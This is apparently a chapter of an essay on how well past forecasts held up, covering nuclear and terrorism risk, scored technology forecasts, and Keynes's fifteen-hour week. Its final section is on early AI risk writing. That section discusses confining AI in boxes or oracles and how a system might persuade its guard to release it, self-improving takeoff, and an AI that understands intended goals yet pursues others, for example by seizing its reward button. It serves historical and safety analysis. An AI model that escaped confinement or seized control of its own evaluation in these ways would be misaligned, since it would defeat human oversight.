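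Forecasters still divide along these lines. In a study of the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, Open Nuclear Network (2024) found that the more worried participants often mentioned wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of weapons, new military technology and the decay of arms control. The less worried relied on deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the assumption that most nuclear states will act rationally. Mueller argues that people in the Cold War wrongly inferred "desperate intent from apparent capacity", and he thinks that people who fear terrorism make the reverse mistake of inferring capacity from intent.

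### Terrorists and biological weapons

In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by the US Congress, forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". *The Clock Is Ticking*, a later progress report by the commission, opens with this forecast. It gave no number of victims, though people often remember it as a prediction of mass casualties. The commission's chairman, Senator Bob Graham, broadened it further by telling the Senate that it covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons (Graham, in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*). In its final report card, the commission (2010) called the assessment unanimous and thought a biological weapon was the more likely kind.

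No terrorist killed large numbers of people with any of these weapons by the deadline, but the forecast could arguably be defended on Graham's definition. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator, and they harmed nobody. In 2015, about two years after the deadline, the group Islamic State used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea, according to international investigators. As with videotex, a broad definition turns a failed forecast into a nearly correct one, here by counting incidents like the ricin letters, which hardly anyone who read the headlines in 2008 was expecting.

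The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complains that the commission's report never explains, in more than 100 pages, how the members arrived at "more likely than not", beyond having talked to many experts. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that one member, Henry Sokolski, criticised the prediction. A forecast of slightly over 50 percent should fail nearly half the time, so five years without an attack are only weak evidence against it. The lack of stated reasoning is a bigger fault than the failed prediction, since nobody can tell which step was wrong.

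Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best test of whether intent is enough for a deadly biological attack. Its leaders wanted mass death, and it had plenty of money and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to make and release biological weapons, but caused no confirmed casualties. The sect then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

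Aum's failed attempt counts against the idea that nobody wants to carry out such attacks. It also supports Mueller's argument, made about nuclear weapons, that would-be terrorists have to succeed at every one of a series of steps. But Aum is only one case, and it predates AI models that can advise on laboratory work, so the difficulty may not last.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though some scientists dispute this. If the bureau was right, the defence programme supplied both the skill and the material. States had the skill on a much larger scale. The Soviet Union never used biological weapons in a war, even though it secretly expanded its programme after joining the 1972 treaty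 that bans them.

The outcome of a bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker depends on how COVID-19 began. In the early 2000s Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 killed more than a million people before the deadline. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about its origin, and the bet was still unsettled when the deadline passed.

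Nobody disputes that the damage was large enough, so the bet depends on how it came about, and the evidence on that is poor. Rees also combined two quite different mechanisms, laboratory accidents and terrorism, in one prediction. If he won because of an accident, that would not be evidence about the risk from terrorists.

### What 81 quiet years are worth

Mueller argues that since none of the predicted nuclear disasters has happened, either people have overstated the risks or we are "the luckiest people in history". A short calculation shows that there is a lot of room between the two. If the chance of a nuclear attack is *p* every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the end of 2026, 81 years had passed since the bombing of Nagasaki, and for an annual risk of 1 percent:

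0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The chance of surviving this long would be about 44 percent at a risk of 1 percent a year, and about 92 percent at 0.1 percent. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, so eight decades of survival are only weak evidence for it. These percentages are best read as averages, since the real risk has surely varied from year to year and was far higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in most years.

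The same record is strong evidence against high estimates. At a congressional hearing in 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20 percent, or perhaps 10. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, calculated that 20 percent a year amounts to nearly 90 percent over ten years, and preferred a figure about ten times lower. At 20 percent a year, the chance of no explosion in the 19 years after the hearing would have been about 1.4 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have been 68 percent. Snow's claim of certainty fails by the same reasoning, and Mueller is right about forecasts of that kind.

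The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* puts the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail at about 1 percent a year. Its reasoning is that, to the nearest power of ten, 10 years seems too short an estimate of how long deterrence will last and 1,000 years too long, which leaves 100. This argument is rough, but the record of non-use does not refute it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How Confident Should a Nuclear Optimist Be* goes further and says that 64 years of non-use justify 95 percent confidence about only the next 21. Those 21 years are the average wait at the highest steady risk that the record leaves plausible, so the figure is a pessimistic bound and a poor best guess.

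People can also work under such a risk for a whole career without seeing an accident. *Hellman analysis of 1957 Army report on acceptable risk* discusses a 1950s US Army study that set the acceptable chance of an accidental atomic bomb explosion at 1 in 125, apparently per year. An officer who served for forty years at that level of risk would have had a 73 percent chance of retiring without an explosion.

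Survivorship bias is the error of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. Anyone looking back at the nuclear record will find no war that killed everyone, however high the risk of one was. Philosophers disagree about how far this should weaken the evidence, but the problem applies fully only to a war that leaves no observers. A terrorist bomb, an accident or a war between two smaller powers would have left billions of people alive, so the absence of these events is ordinary evidence against Snow's forecast that some bombs would go off.

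Near misses are better evidence of the risk than the absence of war alone. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, replying to Mueller in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, argued that there had been enough near misses to demonstrate the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the radar showed no attack and that a faulty computer chip had caused the alarm. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a government weapons engineer later judged that one low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation.

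Estimating a probability from such events requires judging how likely each was to end in a nuclear explosion. Suppose there were ten near misses in 81 years, each with a 5 percent chance of ending in an explosion (these figures are invented). The average risk would be about 0.6 percent a year, and the chance of escaping all ten would be 60 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance instead, the annual risk would be fifty times smaller. Mueller can read the false alarm as a success for the safeguards, since officers compared the radar reports in time. The bomber accident is harder to read that way because so little prevented an explosion.

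Governments also learn from near misses, so old ones are a doubtful guide to present risk. Technicians replaced the faulty chip. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock in 1968, after further crashes in Spain and Greenland, which removed one way a bomb might have gone off.

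## Civilian technologies: scored collections of forecasts and what the scores leave out

The forecasts about air raids and nuclear war are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often forecasters get a mechanism wrong. A fairer test is to score every prediction in a list, which researchers have done several times, mostly for civilian technologies. Their results show reasonably well how often predicted technologies appear, but very little about how often people then use them as the forecaster expected.

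### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel score the list. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication had come true in time. In each of the other eight fields, which included defence, aerospace and health, the figure was 50 percent or less.

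In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that eight experts independently graded each forecast from 1 to 5. The grades were "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true, "Okay" for a good one that had come true, "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

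Scores on this scale depend on how surprising a forecast was as well as whether it was correct. If seven judges gave a correct but unexciting forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it would average 2.125 and fail. The share of innovations that actually arrived may therefore be a little above 45 percent.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected about twice as many. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser makes a good argument for reading it as a forecast that 90 to 95 of the hundred would happen. The book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If those were the less likely items,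 Kahn and Wiener must have put everything on the main list above 83 percent.

### Two more studies with different rules

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much better record. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate, and suggested that computing's rising performance and falling cost were already visible in 1967.

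The score is high partly because Kott and Perconti used a lenient standard. They counted a technology if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete working system, offered one for sale or put one into even experimental use. They deliberately left out adoption, because armies often buy a new weapon only when a war makes it necessary. In their view, the progress of a technology and the politics around it "deserve to be forecasted separately". That suits their purpose of helping managers decide what research to fund, but it means the 0.76 is a score for capability alone.

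The same five works also contained many predictions about how armies would fight in 2020. Kott and Perconti thought many were exceptionally prescient, but did not score them because they were outside the study's scope.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a broader study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. About a third of those succeeded. The success rate was 37 percent for technology, 41 percent for population and 18 percent for the economy.

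Mullins scored every forecast on timing. The event had to happen close to the predicted date, within a margin of 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1967 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded only if the event came between about 1990 and 2010. A technology that arrived in 1980 would fail, though Albright's panel could have counted it as correct. Among the 12 forecasts with the largest timing errors, nine failed because the event came at least 27 years earlier than predicted, and in five of those nine it had already happened when the forecast was made.

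The study's numbers do not support its headline finding that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, but forecasts based on expert opinion, nearly all from RAND's 1964 poll, succeeded 17 percent of the time. The statistical test checked whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and a negative result does not show that the method did better.

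The choice of scoring rule can change a score greatly. Kott and Perconti contrast their score of 0.76 with the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found in 2013 for forecasts more than ten years ahead. Fye and colleagues used the same 30 percent window as Mullins. The two studies scored different forecasts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rule, but it could easily be most of it.

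Mullins's method can score adoption when a forecast mentions it. In the report's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. The study gives no separate success rates for the two kinds of claim. It also excludes forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify. Many predictions about social response take that form, including the British prediction that bombing would cause mass panic. In practice, Mullins dropped only eight forecasts for being causal or too vague, so either the documents contained few causal forecasts or the researchers rarely extracted them.

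### Muehlhauser's reasons for caution

Muehlhauser reviewed these studies and others for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them about how accurate long-range forecasts are. He was particularly unimpressed by the study his own organisation had paid for, and advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

Vague wording is the most basic problem, and it seems to affect forecasts of adoption more than forecasts of capability. One of the review's examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The Internet met this description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is not ambiguous in this way. Forecasters tend to give physical quantities in units,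 but they usually describe uptake with words like "wide", "pervasive" and "in use".

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90. Kott and Perconti even removed the qualifications their sources gave, changing "X may be available if the research succeeds" to "X will be available".

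Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether a high score reflects skill or easy questions. For example, a forecaster could score well by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser is not convinced by Mullins's 21 percent baseline, and it does look arbitrary, since it depends on the assumption that every event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. It would be better to compare the forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the trend, or with a poll of educated people taken at the time of the forecasts.

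The scores also depend on which forecasts are selected. Muehlhauser complains that people who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few prescient examples, while sceptics cite a few disasters. Scoring whole lists helps, but somebody still has to choose the lists and decide which items are clear enough to score. Mullins could not check 43 percent of the usable forecasts. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that arrived without any of their sources having predicted them, which they call a more profound limitation. This is a serious gap for anyone applying such scores to risk.

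### Six forecasts scored again

The table below codes six items from the Kahn and Wiener list separately for capability, pathway, adoption and social response. The first three items are among the four the panel rated best, and the last three are among the four it rated worst. The coding is illustrative, and a second coder might well disagree about some of the entries.

| Forecast | Capability | Pathway | Adoption | Social response |
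|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71. Cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" | Right | Right, but hedged | Not stated | Not stated |
| 74. Pervasive business use of computers | Existed by 1967 | Not stated | Right | Not stated |
| 82. Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Right | Right | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27. Use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power and research | Partly existed by 1967 | Partly right | Mostly wrong | Not stated |
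| 79. Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Wrong | Untested | Not stated | Not stated |
| 19. Human hibernation for hours or days | Wrong | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Item 27 is the best example of what a single score can hide. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device under the Nevada desert, leaving a crater about 1,280 feet wide and 320 feet deep. Nuclear excavation was therefore possible five years before Kahn and Wiener published their list, but it was still uncertain whether anyone would want it. American engineers planned canals and harbours, and set off underground explosions that released natural gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and there was no prospect of selling it. The 1963 test ban also forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made it hard to dig a canal this way. The United States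 gave up the programme in the 1970s.

The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, the last in 1988. It used them to make a reservoir, create underground storage and put out burning gas wells. Kott and Perconti's rule accepts experimental use in any developed country, so the excavation part of item 27 would be entirely true. Albright's panel rated the whole item among the four worst of the hundred forecasts. Both ratings are defensible, but neither reflects the fact that the technique worked and almost nobody wanted it.

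Nobody had a cheap and effective missile defence system by 2000, but this technical failure may have had a partly social cause. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed by treaty to limit such defences, which gave them less reason to spend money on improving them.

The blank cells matter more than the filled ones. None of the six forecasts covers how people would react, and only two predict adoption, through the word "use". The basic capability in both already existed in 1967, so there was little capability left to forecast. The list therefore contains hardly any material for comparing forecasts of capability with forecasts of deployment, however carefully a panel scores it. The good record in computing and communication has the same limit, and the 1982 videotex study would have done well on such a list.

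### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) is a better test because it predicts both an ability and what people would do with it, although the ability belongs to a whole economy rather than to one machine. Keynes expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to rise between four and eight times in a hundred years. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would then be enough work to keep people contented. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* lists similar forecasts by the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller.

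In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) compares Keynes's forecast with what happened in Britain. The hours are men's hours, since Keynes was clearly writing about men's work.

| | 1931 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 400 to 800 | 515 |
| Hours of paid work a year | 2,500 | 780 | 1,840 |

Output had reached the range Keynes forecast with a fifth of the century still to go, but working hours had fallen only 38 percent of the way to his figure.

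In the United States the contrast is sharper. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds American output per person on track for the full eightfold increase. The average full-time week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so Keynes was extending a century-long trend. The week continued to shorten, to just under 39 hours in 1970, and the essay would have scored well that year on both output and hours. The decline then stopped, and in 2012 the average American worker worked 38.5 hours.

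The forecast of a fifteen-hour week was wrong, or at best too early to be useful. If British working hours kept falling at their 1981–2011 rate, men would reach a fifteen-hour week in the 2150s. At the American rate since the 1970s, they would never reach it.

Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Since the early 1970s, the typical American family's income has grown much more slowly than average output per person. The typical family's income rose by 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 percent a year from then until 2012. At the growth rate for the whole period, it would multiply by about three and a half over a century, which is below the low end of Keynes's range. On this view, Keynes was wrong about living standards too, and people kept working because they never became as rich as he expected.

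The timing supports Friedman, since incomes and hours both changed course in the early 1970s. He also uses timing to argue against other explanations. Work has become safer and more pleasant, which could make people less eager to avoid it, but the move from farms and factories to offices was well under way long before the working week stopped shrinking. Social habits change slowly, but they had not prevented a century of falling hours.

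Evidence in Crafts's paper counts against inequality as the main cause, at least in Britain. If people kept working long hours because their incomes had stagnated, the best-paid should have cut their hours most. Between 1974 and 2014, highly educated British men increased their paid work from 320 to 332 minutes a day, averaged over the whole week, while the least educated cut theirs from 356 to 318. Friedman could answer that inequality also raises the reward for long hours at the top. That is probably true, but it is a different explanation from slow-growing incomes.

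Crafts's own explanation is longer retirement. In 1931 a 20-year-old man could expect fewer than five years of retirement, and by 2011 he could expect more than sixteen. A man of 65 could expect to live 18.3 more years in 2011, compared with 11.4 in 1931, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to keep the same standard of living. This gives people a reason to keep working full time in middle age even when they could afford not to. Other economists, whose views Crafts summarises, put more weight on new goods that create new wants, on advertising and on the desire to keep up with the neighbours. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

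Keynes's forecast looks much better when measured over a lifetime. Crafts calculates that the time a young man could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011, compared with about 53 percent in a lifetime version of the forecast. Keynes never made a lifetime forecast, so Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have assumed about life expectancy and retirement. For leisure alone, the rise was about 42 percent, against an implied forecast of 56 percent. Most of the difference between the 58 and 42 percent increases is housework, which men took on as married women went out to work.

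Keynes predicted a short working week, so it would be too generous to count his forecast as correct because of the lifetime figures. They do show that people took much of their leisure at the end of their lives, a possibility the essay did not consider. Keynes also dreaded what ordinary people would do with so much free time, but British surveys from 2011 to 2015 found people more satisfied with their lives at 65 and 70 than at any earlier adult age.

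### How often capability and mechanism forecasts diverge

No published study measures how often forecasts get a capability right but its deployment mechanism wrong. The most direct evidence is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had been fulfilled or were being fulfilled. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself. Expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy.

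Wise's result supports the idea that mechanisms are harder to forecast than capabilities, but the record of TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, is evidence against it in the case of adoption. TechCast asks experts when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, its forecasts ten years ahead have typically been wrong by only one to three years. That is good, though TechCast seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent. Adoption figures also leave out what people used the technology for and how others responded.

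Exact accuracy rates for capability forecasts and mechanism forecasts are not enough to work out how often the capability is right and the mechanism wrong. Suppose 60 percent of capability forecasts and 40 percent of mechanism forecasts are right (both figures are invented). If every correct mechanism forecast accompanies a correct capability forecast, the capability is right and the mechanism wrong in 20 percent of cases. If the two are never right together, this happens in 60 percent of cases. The mechanism could therefore be wrong for anywhere from a third to all of the correct capability forecasts. To narrow the range, researchers need both claims from the same forecaster about the same technology.

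A proper study would therefore use a fixed rule to collect pairs of claims, one about capability and one about mechanism, from documents that were not picked for their fame. Separate groups of coders would score the two kinds of claim without seeing each other's results. Otherwise, a coder who knows that a technology flopped may mark down the prediction that it would work. If a forecaster never mentioned adoption, the study would record no prediction about it rather than a wrong one. The study would also compare the mechanism forecasts with a baseline, such as the assumption that people will go on using new technology the way they use the current kind, and count the important uses that nobody predicted.

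The number of forecasts required is large but manageable. If the mechanism fails in about 30 percent of the cases where the capability arrives, researchers need roughly 80 such cases to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. At Albright's success rate of 45 percent, they would need about 180 forecasts that state both a capability and a mechanism. If, as a guess, only one forecast in five states a mechanism, they would have to review about 900 forecasts, somewhat more than Mullins extracted. Kott and Perconti's five sources would be a sensible place to start, because their capability forecasts have already been scored and nobody has yet scored their predictions about how armies would fight in 2020.

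## How early AI risk writers expected advanced AI to be built and released

Early writers on the dangers of advanced AI usually described how people would build and release it as well as what it could do, so their forecasts allow a better comparison of capability and mechanism than Kahn and Wiener's list. Between 2007 and 2017, the best known tended to imagine a project, often small, that would give a system an explicit goal and keep it isolated until it seemed safe. Instead, large companies trained systems on huge amounts of human text, released them to the public and connected them to the internet, and more than a billion people now use AI.

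These writers forecast AI capabilities well. When the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about machine intelligence in 2008, both thought it would probably arrive this century and would matter enormously. Yudkowsky also argued that a machine that could replace a human at something like biological research could learn many other jobs. The strongest systems of 2026 are indeed general, and the same model can write software and prove theorems.

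### The debate over a sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a fast, local takeoff. Yudkowsky expected an AI to start improving itself and become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. The recurring image was a "brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought that many AI systems and their owners would improve together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this view to the Industrial Revolution, which did not happen at a single moment.

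Building advanced AI in a small project was a serious plan at the time. In 2006 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) scored the debate claim by claim and concluded that Hanson had done a little better. The clearest difference was over computing power. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power researchers used for training doubled about every six months.

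Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy spending to researchers not being clever enough to manage with less. He may be right, in which case the claim about what is possible on a desktop computer could still be correct. But the forecast of who would build advanced AI would still be wrong, because a few people in a basement can't afford what the leading companies spend.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need to learn from human culture. Hanson thought people got most of their power from accumulated knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could skip much of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view. But Go is a closed game that a program can practise against itself. The general systems were trained on a large share of everything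 people have written, so Hanson's view fits them better, although 1a3orn thought the original predictions were too unclear to show that either of them was right.

Yudkowsky was wrong about whether AI projects could learn from each other. In 2008 he saw a great variety of designs and expected an improvement to one system to be of little use to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out varied and then settle on a standard form. AI designs have since largely settled on the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text.

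Hanson's views in 2008 were right about the economics of AI, but he too made bad predictions about what kind of system it would be. He thought highly of Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand, which Yudkowsky correctly dismissed. He also thought it slightly more likely that the first machine intelligence would be a scanned human brain running on a computer.

Some claims of a correct forecast depend on what people remember having said, but a forecaster can't get credit for a mechanism that the text doesn't clearly state. Yudkowsky has claimed that he argued in the debate for simple designs that generalise widely, and that the language model GPT-3 proved him right. 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and found only related claims that a sympathetic reader might interpret that way.

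### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was much more cautious in predicting who would build the first superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought it might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and that a lone hacker "cannot be excluded". He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to success. Private companies still run the leading projects.

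Bostrom also described a long period of ordinary commercial use before AI became dangerous. AI would drive cars, run household robots and fly military drones, with occasional accidents, and people would learn from experience that smarter systems were safer. By then the industry would be too big and important for anyone to stop. This was a good forecast of adoption and the commercial pressure behind it. However, Bostrom's examples were mostly physical machines, while the first AI products to reach a mass public produced text.

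In the book, Bostrom also forecast how far ahead the leader would be. He compared when the first and second superpower acquired six technologies, such as the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, and found gaps of one month to five years. He concluded that a gap of a few months to a few years was typical. The gaps between the leading AI companies have been near the short end of that range.

A short lead could still be decisive if progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the project reaches superintelligence, a rival six months behind would still be three months short of the first milestone.

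He also gave a simple model of the acceleration. Let *I* be the system's ability and *c* the constant effort that people put into improving it. Suppose that improvement gets easier as the system gets better. Then ability grows at a steady percentage rate:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*

Bostrom set *c* so that ability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort to the human effort, the equation becomes:

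d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

If the system starts contributing when its effort equals the human effort (*I* = *c*), the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Ability then grows without limit as the eighteenth month approaches, unless the system first reaches the physical limits of computing. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration, and the result depends on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. A doubling time that shortens as AI takes over more of the research could be a sign of this kind of growth. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, but no project has yet gained a large lead over the others within weeks.

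### Keeping the system in a box

Much of the early literature is about how to confine an AI and still get some use out of it. Bostrom described a computer with no network connection, inside a metal mesh that would stop it from sending radio signals. People would communicate with it through a text terminal, or allow it only yes-or-no answers. One version, which he called an oracle, would work from a stored copy of the internet, answer a single question and be reset before the next. A cautious owner could build several oracles that couldn't communicate with each other and trust an answer only if they all agreed.

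Bostrom recognised that confinement might not be enough. A clever system might persuade its guard to let it out, and a completely isolated one would be "rather useless". Most of what he wrote about confinement was advice, so it would be unfair to score it as a failed forecast. But in his account of how a catastrophe might happen, he does predict that developers will test a general system in a controlled environment and let it out only after seeing nothing but good behaviour.

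Developers do test their systems before release, but they did not limit them to a narrow channel for long. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, looked a little like an oracle. It took in and produced text, its training data included a large sample of the internet, and each conversation began afresh. However, millions of people could question it at once, and within a year OpenAI had let it browse the web and run programs. It did so for a reason Bostrom had already given, that confinement makes a system less useful.

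One part of the oracle idea has worked very well. Bostrom suggested asking an untrusted system for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. AI systems now write proofs that a computer can check step by step, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Bostrom also described a disaster in which an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware. Harmless proofs are not much evidence against that scenario, because it involves a system too powerful for anyone to stop.

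Wide release changes the danger without clearly making it larger or smaller. Users find faults that a team working in secret would miss, and they find them while systems are still fairly weak. But a safety plan that depends on keeping the system away from networks and people no longer fits how people use AI.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold back a language model, out of concern about misuse rather than escape. The model, GPT-2, could write realistic paragraphs of text. Synced (2019) reports that OpenAI withheld the code and training data because it feared people would misuse the model, for example to generate fake news stories. OpenAI first released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, and it wrote that malicious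 use of that version, or findings from a partner, could change its plan for the full model of about 1.5 billion. It released the full model that November.

After monitoring GPT-2's use for nine months, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company found no code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text improved. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect.

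Nine uneventful months with a weak model are little evidence about stronger ones. Releasing the model in stages limited the possible damage in one respect, because OpenAI could have stopped before the next version, although it could not take back one that people had already downloaded. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, the head of another AI institute, applauded the intent but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, saw the release as practice for higher-stakes decisions, for which the field had no historical examples.

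OpenAI's researchers predicted the beneficial uses of language models fairly well. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) listed help with prose, poetry and programming, and writing and programming later became everyday uses. But from 2020 OpenAI changed how it released its main models. It sold access over the internet and kept the model files private, so it could watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It had no such control over GPT-2 once the files were public.

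### What a system understands and what it pursues

The longest argument over the early forecasts is about human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device that makes any outcome its owner specifies more likely. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner asks for the distance between her and the building's centre to increase. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she might fall from a window instead. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

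Later writers applied the problem to programming. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that computer languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer who wanted an AI to promote it would have to define it in mathematical operations and memory addresses. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

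Language models don't usually behave like the broom. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued from this that MIRI's researchers should think alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend, somewhat easier than they used to. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. His claim was about specification, which means having a function people can consult that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding alone would not provide such a function, because an AI could understand values and still lie about them or stay silent. He argued that GPT-4 came close to providing one, because people could ask it about an outcome and get a judgement about as good as an average person's.

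Yudkowsky replied in a note added to the 2007 essay in May 2024. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what developers would have to make a superintelligence want, not about what it could understand. In the later discussion, he added that a good judge of outcomes would not solve the problem, since nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen target. If the judge were a person pressing a button, a capable AI might drug the person or seize the button.

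The early texts support Yudkowsky's view that an AI could understand what people meant without acting on it. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI pursuing a goal in a way its programmers didn't intend "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" and carry on anyway. In a 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI warned that it was not enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals".

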